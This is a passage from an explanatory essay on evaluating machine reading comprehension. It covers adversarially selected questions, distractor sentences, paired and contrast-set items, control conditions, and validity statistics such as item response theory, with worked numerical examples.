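Sung and colleagues applied the measure to four sets of trivia and fact-checking questions, using models up to 2024. Their own set, AdvQA, scored 0.31, and an older one, TrickMe, scored 0.13. FM2 and Bamboogle scored −0.07 and −0.21, meaning they were easier for the models than for people. In 2020, TrickMe had been the most adversarial of the four. A set of questions can stop being adversarial even if the questions stay the same, so a claim that a test is hard for models should include a date.

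*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) also combines model failures with human checks. Its 544 text and image questions are meant to be easy for people. To qualify, a starting question had to cause at least one error when five models each tried it four times. This requirement is easy to meet by chance. If every model had a 98% chance of answering correctly on every try, a question would meet it about a third of the time (1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%).

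The researchers wrote variants of each starting question, which also had to cause a failure, and began with 315 complete families of questions. Four people then tried each starting question, and the researchers dropped the 64 families for which fewer than three people succeeded. A further audit removed 115 of the remaining 251 families for ambiguity, wrong answers, faulty variants or grading problems. The audit removed almost half of the families even though people had already answered their starting questions, which suggests that a search for failures can collect many flawed items.

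None of the models in the final results were used to select the questions, so none automatically scored zero. The best five got 96% to 98% right on a single try. Individual people got 90.8% of the starting questions right, and the human check had already removed the questions they found hardest. By this measure, the best models now do at least as well as a typical person on questions that were chosen because models failed them.

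Kelly and colleagues are more interested in consistency. The same five models averaged 85.8% when credit required correct answers on all 16 tries, four for each question in a family. But the researchers had chosen questions that earlier models got wrong, and when a family had one more flawless variant than it needed, they dropped the one that models found easiest. The 85.8% therefore doesn't show that the models are unreliable on 14% of simple tasks, and they are presumably more consistent on simple questions in general.

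### When selected questions can rank systems

A question chosen because a model fails it can still show a real failure. GPT-3.5 answered "Winkelried", and a person who reads the longer list carefully can see that he wasn't the chief executive of Goldman Sachs. This is enough to show a failure if the question is sound and the model makes the error repeatedly. The example doesn't show how often GPT-3.5 makes such errors, because the search for failures left out the questions it got right.

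When questions are chosen because a model fails them, the systems being ranked should have had no part in the selection, and neither should close relatives built on the same base model. Phang and colleagues recommend using a wide range of models to select questions and not judging a test's difficulty by the score of a model that selected them. If two systems swap places when a different model is used to select the questions, the test hasn't shown which is better. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of visual perception, removes questions that models already answer but does not name those models, so its documentation describes the effect on its rankings as unknown.

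Another option is to hold competitions in which people try to fool each system, as Bowman and Dahl suggest. Each system is scored by how hard it was to find valid questions that fooled it, so no single model determines the test for the others. Contestants would need to put the same effort into each system, or the one they tried least to fool would look the most robust.

Test makers can also keep the discarded questions and test every system on a random sample of them. In the example with 1,000 questions, the better model scores 50% on the 200 selected questions and 100% on the 800 discarded ones, so its overall score is 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 100 = 90%. The weaker model scores 70% on both sets, so its overall score is 70%. The selected questions still show where each model fails, but the overall scores rank the models correctly.

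## Paired passages that make the inserted sentence matter

In Adversarial SQuAD, the added sentence never contains the answer, so ignoring it is always right. This is still true when AddSentMod moves the sentence to the front of the passage. The fake paragraphs in *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning* are subtler, but they have the same flaw because the answer they contain is always wrong. A system could do well on all these tests by learning to recognize added text and skip it.

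Test makers can fix the flaw by pairing each item with a second version, in which a small change in meaning makes the inserted sentence the one that answers the question. They then count the pair as correct only if the system gets both versions right.

### A twin for the Jeff Dean item

The existing item ends with "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV", and the correct answer is John Elway. To make a paired passage, we can delete the sentence about Elway and end with "Quarterback Jeff Dean was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII". The question stays the same, but the correct answer is now Jeff Dean. Peyton Manning is still in the passage as a wrong answer. Three simple programs would perform as follows.

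| Program | Distractor version | Twin | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skips the last sentence, then matches words | John Elway (right) | Peyton Manning (wrong) | Wrong |
| Takes a name from the last sentence | Jeff Dean (wrong) | Jeff Dean (right) | Wrong |
| Counts exact question words near each name | John Elway (right) | Jeff Dean (right) | Right |

An average over the two versions would not distinguish the skipping program from a system that understands half of the passages in both versions. On 100 such pairs, each gets 100 of the 200 answers right, but the system gets both answers right on 50 pairs and the program on none.

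Pair scores are low even for systems that read fairly well. A system that answers 80% of the questions correctly in each version, with independent errors, gets both versions right in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of pairs. With four versions per group, it would get all four right in only 41% of groups, so scores from groups of different sizes aren't comparable.

The program that counts exact word matches passes this pair because the two final sentences differ in wording as well as meaning. A stricter pair would end one passage with "Quarterback Jeff Dean was 38 when he watched Super Bowl XXXIII" and the other with "when he played in Super Bowl XXXIII". Each of these sentences shares five words with the question, while Elway's sentence shares four, so the program would answer "Jeff Dean" both times and fail.

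Even this pair would not catch a program that takes the first name in any sentence containing "XXXIII". The program would find Elway in one version and Dean in the other, because the twin no longer mentions Elway. To catch such a program, a test maker has to leave the original evidence in place and change what it means.

### Contrast sets

*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) proposed a general form of this design. Experts make small edits to an item from an existing test, usually changing the correct answer. The original and its edited versions form a contrast set, and a model is consistent on the set if it answers every version correctly. The edits keep most of the wording, so any cues in the original remain but often point to the wrong answer.

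The experts did not check which edits fooled a model, to avoid tailoring the test to one model's weaknesses. Gardner and colleagues describe adversarial examples such as Jia and Liang's as almost the opposite of contrast sets, because an adversarial edit changes the model's answer but not the correct answer.

Quoref is a set of questions about which person or thing a phrase refers to. In one of its passages, the secret agent Matt Helm has to "stop the sinister Tung-Tze, armed with spy gadgets", and the question is who has the gadgets. The edited version reads "even though he is armed with spy gadgets". This changes the answer from Helm to Tung-Tze, while both names and nearly all the other words stay in place.

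Gardner and colleagues made contrast sets for ten datasets and tested one strong model of the time on each. These are the results for three reading datasets, DROP, Quoref and BoolQ. DROP's questions require counting, sorting or arithmetic, and BoolQ's are yes-or-no questions. The scores are F1 for DROP and Quoref and accuracy for BoolQ.

| Dataset | Original items | Edited items | Whole sets correct |
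|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0% |
| Quoref | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9% |
| BoolQ | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0% |

The edits could have made the questions harder as well as different. In DROP, some edits added a step of reasoning and others reversed the order of events. Many DROP questions ask which of two events in a war happened first, and the events tend to appear in the same order in the question as in the paragraph. The model scored 67.5 F1 when the edit added a step and 47.3 when it reversed events, so its score fell more when the edit broke a surface cue than when it only lengthened the reasoning.

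Human scores also fell, but by less. On Quoref, people scored 95.2 on the original items and 88.4 on the edited ones, a loss of 6.8 points compared with the model's 15.1. Some of these items may be ambiguous. For instance, a reader could reasonably think that the villain has the gadgets in the original sentence about Tung-Tze.

### Changing the meaning and keeping the words

Schlegel, Nenadic and Batista-Navarro (2020), in *Semantics Altering Modifications for Evaluating Comprehension in Machine Reading*, came closest to the twin described above. They wrote a program that generates reports of imaginary football matches. In one, Naomi Daniel "curled in" a goal from 26 metres and Amanda Collins scored from 23 metres. The question is who scored the farthest goal. Each item has three versions:

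- In the original, the answer is Naomi Daniel.
- In the altered version, Daniel "almost curled in" the goal, so the answer is Amanda Collins.
- In the control version, the sentence about Daniel is missing, so the answer is again Amanda Collins.

The alteration adds one to four words and doesn't change the names, distances or sentence order. A program that picks the name next to the largest number would answer "Naomi Daniel" for both the original and altered versions. It would get the control right, so deleting the evidence isn't enough to detect such a program.

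The control has another use. A model trained on Wikipedia might fail simply because it has never seen a football report. Schlegel and colleagues therefore count only the items where the model got both the original and the control right, and calculate the share of those on which it also got the altered version right:

DICE = (number right on all three versions) / (number right on the original and the control)

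DICE stands for Domain Independent Consistency Evaluation. If a model answers both the original and the control correctly for 600 items, and the altered version correctly for 114 of those, its DICE score is 114 / 600 = 19%.

That was the average across 12 types of model, each trained separately on four reading datasets. The best score was 40%, from a version of the language model ALBERT trained on DROP. People answered 87% of a sample of altered items correctly. When a model got the original version right but the altered version wrong, it repeated the original answer 82% of the time, which is overstability in Jia and Liang's sense.

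The added expressions, such as "almost", also appeared in 5% to 22% of the models' training passages, depending on the dataset. But when the researchers checked 647 training questions with such an expression near the answer, they found only one where it affected which answer was correct, so the training data gave the models almost no examples from which to learn that these words matter.

A BERT model trained on 12,000 original items and their altered versions reached a DICE score of 98%, which supports the view that a failure can come from a gap in training. However, its test items used different sentence templates but came from the same generator as its training items, so the score has the same weakness as BiDAF's high score on AddSent after training on AddSent's distractors. Pairing passages keeps a system from gaining by always skipping a sentence, but the system can still learn the patterns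 of a particular generator.

### Questions that lose their answer

A test maker can also keep the passage the same and change the question. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) added 53,775 unanswerable questions to SQuAD to make SQuAD 2.0. A system tested on it has to decide whether the passage contains an answer, and decline to answer if it doesn't.

Crowdworkers wrote the new questions under two rules. Each question had to be relevant to the paragraph, so that shared words wouldn't reveal which questions had answers. The paragraph also had to contain something of the type the question asked for, so that matching a "who" question to a name wouldn't reveal this either. For example, one paragraph mentions an unnamed 1937 treaty that banned the hunting of some whales, and also the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. The question "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?"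 has no answer in the paragraph, but the name of the 1940 act is a plausible wrong answer.

The best of three systems scored 66.3 F1, compared with 89.5 for people. The same type of system had scored 85.8 on the original SQuAD. When systems and people answered unanswerable questions, roughly half of their answers exactly matched the tempting wrong answers the crowdworkers had in mind.

The study also generated unanswerable questions automatically, using the substitutions from AddSent's first step. Systems trained and tested on these scored up to 89.6 on the development data, compared with 67.6 for the questions that people wrote. The automatic substitutions were evidently much easier for trained systems to detect, which is another reason to be cautious about high scores after training on AddSent.

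SQuAD 2.0 scores each question separately, so a system can earn points by responding the same way every time. A system that always declined to answer would score 48.9 on the test set, because 48.9% of the questions have no answer. If the benchmark paired each unanswerable question with a similar answerable one and gave credit only when a system got both right, this system would score zero.

In *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension*, Welbl, Minervini and colleagues (2020) started from answerable questions. They replaced names or other words in a question and searched for a version that the model answered the same way but with greater confidence. In one passage, the Spanish capture Fort Caroline and rename it San Mateo. When asked for the fort's new name, a BERT model trained on SQuAD 2.0 answered "San Mateo" with 98% confidence. When the question became what Robert Oppenheimer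 "was renamed to" after the Spanish attack, the model still answered "San Mateo", with 99% confidence.

This design keeps the passage, the tempting answer and most of the question fixed. When the search changed only names, it succeeded on 54.7% of the questions that the model had tried to answer. Welbl and colleagues read 100 of the successes and judged that 84% were sound questions that needed a different answer or none. If that share holds for all the successes, the search found real errors on about 46% of the questions. As with AddAny, this is a worst case, because the search could try thousands of changes to each question. It doesn't show how often the model would miss a single random name change.

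Welbl and colleagues then trained the model on altered questions labeled as unanswerable. The search now succeeded on only 18.9% of questions, but the model had also become more likely to label a question unanswerable. Its F1 fell from 77.1 to 72.2 on answerable questions and rose from 76.0 to 80.7 on unanswerable ones. Some of the apparent gain in reading may just reflect this shift toward labeling questions unanswerable.

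The same kind of training, which involved no distractors, raised a BERT model's F1 on Jia and Liang's tests from 66.0 to 70.3 on AddSent and from 74.9 to 76.5 on AddOneSent. Caution can't explain these gains, because every question in those tests has an answer. Learning to take more account of the question seems to have made the model slightly harder to distract, which is modest evidence that some errors on distractor tests come from poor reading of the question.

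### Which words drove the answer

A system can answer correctly on both passages in a pair and still rely on the wrong words. Ray Choudhury and colleagues propose the criterion that a system should rely mainly on information that a competent speaker would find relevant. They tested systems against this criterion by combining altered items with saliency scores, which estimate how much each word of the input affected the answer.

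Some of their items compare two things, such as which of two films came out earlier. Replacing "earlier" with "later" switches the answer to the other film, while the passage and both candidates stay the same. Other items require the reader to work out whom a pronoun refers to. In one, the composer Górecki mentions his grandfather in Dachau and an aunt in Auschwitz, and the question is who had the aunt. The altered passage has an extra sentence that introduces a nephew, Mike Wazowski, and continues "He had an aunt in Auschwitz". The inserted text changes the answer to Wazowski.

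They trained five models on each kind of question. The F1 scores below include results from a harder comparison test, in which the new comparison word had not appeared in the training questions.

| Model | Pronouns, original | Pronouns, altered | Comparison, original | Comparison, altered | Comparison, unseen word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 92.0 | 70.7 | 99.4 | 98.9 | 77.2 |
| BERT-large | 86.2 | 50.8 | 98.9 | 93.1 | 68.7 |
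| BERT-base | 82.5 | 39.2 | 98.4 | 91.8 | 58.1 |
| BERT-small | 67.2 | 29.4 | 68.2 | 45.3 | 57.1 |

All the models did much worse when the inserted sentence changed the answer to a pronoun question. On comparison questions, the larger models scored nearly perfectly until the questions used new wording. BERT-base then scored 58.1, not far above chance for a choice between two films. It had apparently learned how to respond to particular words, such as "earlier" and "later", rather than how to compare dates.

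Ray Choudhury and colleagues measured saliency in two ways. Occlusion hides a word and records how much the model's probability for the start of the answer changes. Integrated gradients gradually turns a blank input into the real one and adds up how strongly the model's output responds to each word along the way. For comparison questions, they checked whether the comparison word scored significantly higher than words that shouldn't matter, and for pronoun questions they ran the same check on the words that refer to the right person.

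The two methods gave opposite results about which model used the right words more often. On comparison questions that RoBERTa-large apparently got right in both versions, occlusion favored the comparison word in 67.0% of cases, but integrated gradients did so in only 33.8%. For BERT-small, the figures were 16.3% with occlusion and 86.3% with integrated gradients. At least one of the methods must therefore be a poor guide to how these models work.

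A word can also have a high saliency score for the wrong reason. BERT-small correctly answered 87% of the original questions containing "earlier", "first" or "older", but only 28% of those with other comparison words. It may have relied heavily on the three frequent words because it had memorized what usually follows them. Similarly, a high score for "38" in the Elway passage would show that the number affected the answer, but not that the system had connected it with Elway's age. The altered items are more informative because they change what the relevant words mean and test whether the answer changes accordingly.

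### Pairs for language models

Researchers have also used such groups to test large language models. *CONDAQA* (Ravichander, Gardner and Marasović, 2022) builds them around negation. In one passage, a fire destroys nearly all of a musician's possessions "with the exception of a guitar and a prized Jaguar automobile". An edit moves the guitar to the list of things destroyed, so he could not have used it after the fire.

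Each CondaQA question comes with the original passage and three edited ones. One edit changes what the negation applies to, another removes the negation, and the third paraphrases it. The paraphrase keeps the meaning, so a system that changes its answer after every edit will fail. Each group of four passages can therefore expose both overstability and oversensitivity. *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation* (2025) argues that success on whole groups is a better sign of robustness than ordinary accuracy.

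In 2022, the best model answered 73% of the questions correctly but got only 42% of the groups entirely right, while people got 81% of the groups right. Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025), in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, found only slightly higher group scores for newer models. OpenAI's o3-mini answered 72.4% of the questions about the original passages correctly but got only 45.9% of the groups right. For Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, the scores were 78.8% and 48.5%. Unlike the best model of 2022, neither was trained on CondaQA, so the small gain understates the progress. Both are also well behind the best models of late 2026.

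*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) adapts the idea to multiple-choice questions. A language model changes each question as little as possible so that a different option becomes correct. The options and their order stay the same, so any cues in them do too. A model that chose its answer from the options alone would choose the same one both times and get the rewritten question wrong.

### New cues, costs and unnatural passages

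Edits can leave traces that let a system tell edited passages from originals. If each passage had only two plausible answers, the system could then pass many pairs by switching answers whenever it detected an edit. Ravichander and colleagues looked for such traces by training a BERT model to identify the type of edit from the passage alone. The model did only slightly better than chance, mostly by detecting missing negations. The edited passages were also about as predictable to a language model as the originals.

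The generator evidently left more clues to the answers in the football reports. Schlegel and colleagues trained a model without the questions, and it answered 28% of the altered items correctly, while guessing among candidates of the right type gave 14%. The clues are far too weak to account for the 79% that a model reached with the full text.

A more practical objection is that writing the twins takes time. For most of their datasets, Gardner and colleagues needed one to three minutes per edit, or about 17 to 50 hours for 1,000 edited items. At three minutes each, twins for the roughly 787 altered questions in Adversarial SQuAD would take about 39 hours, plus the time to check them. Larger projects take much longer. CondaQA took 36 crowdworkers about seven months, with more than 15 rounds of feedback from the researchers.

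Language models can write edits far more cheaply than people can, but Gill and colleagues found that the resulting tests were usually easier. They had GPT-4 Turbo write new versions of CondaQA and DROP items, kept the valid ones, and tested five models on both these and human-written versions. On DROP, GPT-4o got 34% of the human-written pairs right and 60% of the generated ones. The models also ranked differently on CondaQA, as these percentages of correctly answered groups show.

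| Model | Written by people | Written by GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 51.2 | 36.4 |
| o3-mini | 41.9 | 52.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 39.5 | 45.5 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 39.5 | 38.6 |
| GPT-4o | 37.2 | 47.7 |

Llama ranked first on the human-written groups and last on the generated ones. But the percentages are consistent with samples of only 43 and 44 groups, so a single group changes a score by more than two points, and chance could have produced much of the change in ranking. The 26-point difference for GPT-4o on DROP is harder to explain by chance.

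Harder edits aren't necessarily better. When 16 language researchers judged CondaQA edits without knowing who had written them, they accepted 61.3% of the human edits that changed what a negation applied to and 64.5% of the generated ones. Gill and colleagues think the human edits are harder because people interpret the instructions more freely and write more varied text. Some of the extra difficulty could instead come from flawed edits, although CondaQA's test set excludes most questions on which fewer than four of five checkers agreed.

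A system may also fail a pair because the edited passage is strange. A paragraph that gives a Polish composer a nephew called Mike Wazowski might puzzle a careful reader too. *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models* (2026) shows that implausibility itself causes errors. Models doing another task at the same time often denied that an implausible sentence had its literal meaning. GPT-4o had particular trouble with implausible passive sentences whose main words suggest a sensible meaning, like "The bartender was blended by the cocktail."

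The Jeff Dean twin has this problem, because many language models can name Elway as the Broncos' quarterback in Super Bowl XXXIII without the passage. A model that answered "John Elway" might have read the final sentence correctly but relied on its training instead. Using invented players in both versions, as the football reports do, would avoid the conflict. Test makers can also give both versions to people. If people find the twin as easy as the distractor version, its strangeness is less likely to explain a system's failure, though a language model may still be more sensitive to implausible text than people are.

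## Separating the two abilities with control conditions and statistics

A pair of passages shows whether a system uses an inserted sentence when its meaning matters, but not why a distractor lowers the system's score. A distractor lengthens and interrupts the passage and also offers a wrong answer. To separate these effects, test makers can ask each question in three conditions: with nothing added, with irrelevant text added, and with a competing distractor of the same length in the same place as the irrelevant text.

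For the Elway passage, the competing distractor could be the usual eleven-word sentence about Jeff Dean's jersey. An irrelevant sentence of the same length would be "Most of the valley's rain falls between late October and March". It names no person and shares no content words with the question, so it offers no competing answer.

Both kinds of sentence should appear equally often at the front, middle and end of the passage. Including the original passage, that makes seven versions of each question. A model can answer all seven in separate sessions, but a person would remember the question, so each participant should see only one version, with the versions divided evenly among participants.

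Testing people on the same questions shows whether the questions are still sound after text is added, and how much competent readers normally lose. Suppose people scored 95 with nothing added, 94 with irrelevant text and 91 with a competing distractor. The difference between the last two scores, 3 points, would be the human loss to the distractor's content, and a model that lost 5 points to that content would be close to it.

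### Two models with the same clean and adversarial scores

The scores in this table are invented.

| Model | Nothing added | Irrelevant text | Competing distractor | Cost of added text | Further cost of competing content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 88 | 58 | 2 | 30 |
| B | 90 | 62 | 58 | 28 | 4 |

Adversarial SQuAD has no condition with irrelevant sentences of matched length, so a test like it would give both models 90 and 58 and make them look equally easy to distract. The middle condition splits the 32-point loss into two parts:

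clean − competing = (clean − irrelevant) + (irrelevant − competing)

The distractor's content lowers Model A's score by 30 points beyond the drop that any text of that length would cause, but it lowers Model B's by only 4. Most of Model B's drop comes from having extra text in the passage at all, so a paragraph about rainfall would hurt it nearly as much as one about a rival quarterback.

B's 4 points may understate how much the distractor attracts it. Irrelevant text already makes B miss 28 questions, and a distractor can't make it miss those a second time. If most of B's 42 errors in the last condition are "Jeff Dean", the distractor misled B on many questions it would have missed with irrelevant text anyway, and the subtraction attributes those errors to the effect of added text.

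The subtraction doesn't show whether A matches words or merely overlooks details, or how much of its 90 came from surface cues.

The result also depends on which irrelevant text is used. A sentence about rain lacks a rival answer, but it also differs from the Jeff Dean sentence in topic and style. One solution is to reuse each question's distractor as the irrelevant text for another question. For example, the Jeff Dean sentence contains no rival answer to the question of which city Tesla moved to. Both conditions then contain the same sentences overall and differ only in which question each sentence is paired with.

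### The closest experiments so far

No published study of language models appears to have used this full design, with matched conditions, varied positions, a human group, and questions that require different amounts of inference. Psychologists may have run a similar study on human readers alone.

Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues (2026) came closest in *MUDDLE*. They asked 270 questions about long documents, first with the source document alone and then with two or four others added. The added documents were either on the same topic or taken from the sets collected for other questions. A language model judged the answers. These are the percentages of correct answers with four added documents.

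| Model | Source alone | Random documents | Same-topic documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-mini | 76.3 | 74.8 | 70.7 |
| gemini-3.5-flash | 73.3 | 71.1 | 72.6 |
| grok-4.3 | 74.4 | 70.7 | 68.2 |

Adding random documents lowered gpt-5-mini's score by 1.5 points, and using same-topic documents instead lowered it by another 4.1. The topic effect was statistically significant when Luo and colleagues pooled the results for two and four documents (p = 0.016). Gemini did slightly better with same-topic documents than with random ones.

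The same-topic documents were milder than competing distractors because they only had to share the topic and omit the correct answer, whereas a competing distractor offers a wrong one. The same-topic sets were also about 6% longer than the random sets at the median, and the study had no human group.

*Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading* (Repantis, Gawde and colleagues, 2026) tested two small models on SQuAD. The models received a 50-word excerpt containing the answer, either alone or among 19 others that a search program had ranked as most relevant to the question. In a third condition, 15 of the 19 were replaced with low-ranked excerpts of the same length. Phi-2's F1 score was 70.4 with the excerpt alone, 45.9 with the 19 high-ranked ones and 51.6 after the replacement. Qwen2.5-1.5B's scores were 68.3, 38.7 and 45.5.

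The replacement recovered about 23% of the loss for each model. This figure probably understates the effect of competition, because four highly ranked excerpts remained. The recovery also depended on excerpt length. Qwen regained 6.8 points of F1 with 50-word excerpts but only 2.0 with 80-word excerpts.

*Back to the Question* (2026), a study of image questions, attributed a much larger share of the loss to content. It compared distracting pictures with solid black ones of the same size, which take up as much of the model's input but show nothing. The content of the pictures accounted for 69% to 81% of the loss, depending on the model. By the same calculation, content accounts for 94% (30/32) of Model A's loss and 12.5% of Model B's.

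The type of distractor also affects accuracy. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could find one record among 300. It kept the total length fixed and placed the right record near the beginning, middle and end equally often. Claude Sonnet 4 answered every question correctly when the other records were unrelated or described people with the same surname as the person in the right record. Its accuracy fell to 88.9% when the other records followed the same template as the right one but described different people. Testing only one type of distractor would therefore have given a poor estimate of how easily competing content misleads this model.

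*SCDE* (2020) had earlier used similar conditions with school English exams, in which the reader fills gaps in a passage from a list of sentences, some of which fit nowhere. Models did better when the researchers removed the extra sentences, and they rejected random ones more often than those written by teachers. People chose an average of 0.375 teacher-written distractors per passage, and a trained BERT model chose 0.661. But these distractors were answer options, not text in the passage that readers had to ignore.

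### Questions that need more or less inference

The three conditions vary only the distraction, but a second factor can vary the difficulty of the reading while the distractor stays fixed. If resisting a distractor depends on comprehension, a distractor should lower accuracy more when the correct answer is harder to understand.

It is better to change how the passage states the answer than to change the question, because a distractor that resembles one question may not resemble another. One version could say that John Elway "was 38 when he won Super Bowl XXXIII", and the other that he "turned 38 seven months before he won Super Bowl XXXIII". The second requires a small inference about his age on the day of the game. Both contain the same words from the question, so a program that matches words has about the same chance of answering correctly with either.

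Here are two invented sets of scores for Model A. In both, the scores for direct and inferential passages average 90, 88 and 58, as before. The last column is the score with a competing distractor divided by the score with irrelevant text.

| Pattern | Passage | Nothing added | Irrelevant text | Competing distractor | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate abilities | Direct | 96 | 94 | 62 | 66% |
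| Separate abilities | Inferential | 84 | 82 | 54 | 66% |
| Linked abilities | Direct | 96 | 94 | 80 | 85% |
| Linked abilities | Inferential | 84 | 82 | 36 | 44% |

In the first pattern, the model resists the distractor on about two thirds of the questions it can answer without it, however hard the passage is to understand. We would expect this if comprehension and resistance were independent and the score were their product. In the second pattern, the same distractor lowers the score far more when the answer requires an inference, as McNamara's account of human readers would predict.

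The first pattern is hard to interpret because it depends on the scale. The model keeps the same share of its accuracy on both passages, but it loses more points on the direct one (32 against 28). Its odds of answering correctly also fall more on the direct passage, by a factor of 9.6 against 3.9 for the inferential one. The second pattern doesn't have this problem, since accuracy falls more on the inferential passage by all three measures. But it would show only that the two abilities are linked in this model, because a third cause, such as limited attention, could affect both.

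Luo and colleagues labeled their questions as recall or reasoning, in roughly equal numbers, but didn't report separate results for the two types. They have released their data, so another researcher could make that comparison. *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models* (2026) added irrelevant text to both single-fact questions and questions that combine several facts. It didn't include competing distractors of matched length, and it always put the added text before the evidence.

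### Convergent and discriminant evidence

Researchers can also compare distractor scores with scores on other tests. In 1959 Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed measuring several traits, each by several methods, and tabulating the correlations between all the measurements. Tests of the same trait should correlate strongly even when they use different methods (convergent evidence), and more strongly than tests of different traits do, even when those use the same method (discriminant evidence).

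If a distractor-added test measures comprehension, its scores should correlate more strongly with scores on other comprehension tests than with scores on tests of ignoring distractors that involve no reading. The comprehension tests could ask for written answers about the causes of events in a story. The distractor tests could ask about one picture among several irrelevant ones. Arithmetic word problems with irrelevant facts would be less suitable, since a model has to read those too.

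| Result | With comprehension tests | With non-reading distraction tests |
|---|---|---|
| Supports comprehension | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Supports resistance | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Supports neither | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The outcome in the last row may be the most likely. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) applied a version of Campbell and Fiske's method to 53 models and 56 benchmarks. Its benchmarks of ability covered comprehension, knowledge, reasoning and summarization. Except for summarization, model rankings on tests of different abilities often agreed as closely as rankings on tests of the same ability. Models that are good at one thing tend to be good at the others, which makes it hard to show that a test measures comprehension in particular.

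Desai and colleagues also found that shared format had about twice the weight of shared ability (0.275 against 0.138) when they used both to predict how closely two benchmarks agreed. Two SQuAD-style tests might therefore agree mainly because both ask for short spans of text, so the comprehension tests should include other formats.

The method can still expose a mislabeled test. BBQ is a set of questions about social bias. In one, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the question is which of them is strong. The passage doesn't say, so the correct answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model would choose John, but so might one that reasons badly. Models' accuracy on BBQ agreed more with reasoning tests than with other bias tests, by 0.15 on average (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23).

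Researchers could run the same comparison on Adversarial SQuAD, but they would first need to remove the influence of general ability. Desai and colleagues suggest subtracting the main factor that all the benchmarks share, though they did not do this. Researchers would then subtract Adversarial SQuAD's average correlation with comprehension tests from its average correlation with non-reading distraction tests. In the first row of the table above, the result is −0.4, which favors comprehension.

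Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026), in *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*, collected both convergent and discriminant evidence for a different measure. They trained a small network to estimate, from a model's internal activity before it answers, how much a problem's presentation burdens the model. The convergent evidence is that when similar distractors surrounded a problem, the estimate was higher for the more burdened version about 92% of the time. For discriminant evidence, they made the problems themselves harder, which lowered accuracy by 16.9 points in mathematics and 56.6 in analogies. The estimate moved by only about 6% of the usual gap between plain and burdened versions, up for mathematics and down for analogies, whereas a measure of general difficulty would have risen sharply in both. They list a matched study of people as future work.

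### A response model with two abilities

Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, estimates abilities from the pattern of right and wrong answers across many test takers and items. A version with two abilities could be:

P(correct) = logistic(a₁ × comprehension + a₂ × resistance − difficulty)

The logistic function, 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), turns any number into a probability. Each system has one value for comprehension and one for resistance. Each item has a difficulty and two loadings, a₁ and a₂, which determine how much success on the item depends on each ability.

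Suppose system X has a comprehension of 2 and a resistance of 0, while system Y has the reverse. All three items below have a difficulty of 1.

| Item | a₁ | a₂ | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, nothing added | 1 | 0 | 73% | 27% |
| Distraction without reading | 0 | 1 | 27% | 73% |
| Reading with a competing distractor | 1 | 1 | 73% | 73% |

X and Y are opposites, but they have the same chance of answering the item with the distractor correctly. A test made only of such items could not distinguish them, however many it had. The model therefore needs items that load mainly on one ability. A researcher could fix a₂ at zero for the plain reading items and a₁ at zero for the non-reading ones, then estimate both loadings for the distractor-added items from the data. A large a₁ and a small a₂ would mean those items mostly measure comprehension.

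Fixing the loadings in advance makes this a confirmatory model. An exploratory model finds the abilities from the answers alone, which *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) compares to unsupervised learning. Researchers then have to interpret those abilities, and can easily label one "comprehension" after the fact. But the confirmatory model's assumptions may not hold, because plain reading items often contain competing answers already, as the Elway passage does with Manning, and a system may answer some plain items from surface cues.

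The formula also assumes that one ability can make up for a lack of the other, so a system with 1 on both abilities would have the same 73% chance as X and Y of answering the distractor item correctly. If a reader needs both abilities, multiplying two logistic functions, one for each ability, would be better. With a difficulty of 1 in each function, that system would have a 25% chance, and X and Y would each have about 20%.

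The model also needs many systems. Each item has three unknown numbers, and Jia and Liang's sixteen systems would supply only sixteen right or wrong answers per item to estimate them from. Even with many systems, the data can't separate the two abilities if every system that reads well also resists distractors well.

Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, fitted a two-ability model to the answers of 1,000 language models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions, assigning each question to either science and mathematics or other subjects. The two abilities had a correlation of 0.965, but the two-ability model still predicted unseen answers better than a one-ability model did. Choosing the top 50 language models by overall score would miss about 22% of the best 50 for science and mathematics. Only 869 of the 1,000 language models were distinct, and these came from 50 combinations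 of model family and size, so the sample contained far fewer than 1,000 independent systems.

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) used a simpler procedure with 134 models and eight benchmarks. It estimated one ability per benchmark and then looked for common factors among them. A direct multi-ability fit to the same data led to the same conclusions. The simpler procedure works poorly when single items depend on two abilities, because the benchmark's estimate blends them, and this may well be true of a reading test with added distractors.

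A quicker check is to hide a fifth of the answers and see whether two abilities predict them better than one. Desai and colleagues did this for pairs of benchmarks, scoring predictions on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Using two abilities raised the score by only 0.011 for knowledge and reasoning tests, but by 0.062 when one test rewarded refusing harmful requests and the other penalized needless refusals. If the improvement were as small for plain and distractor-added reading items as for knowledge and reasoning tests, there would be little reason to say they measure two abilities.

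### Paired answers, repeated sampling and sample size

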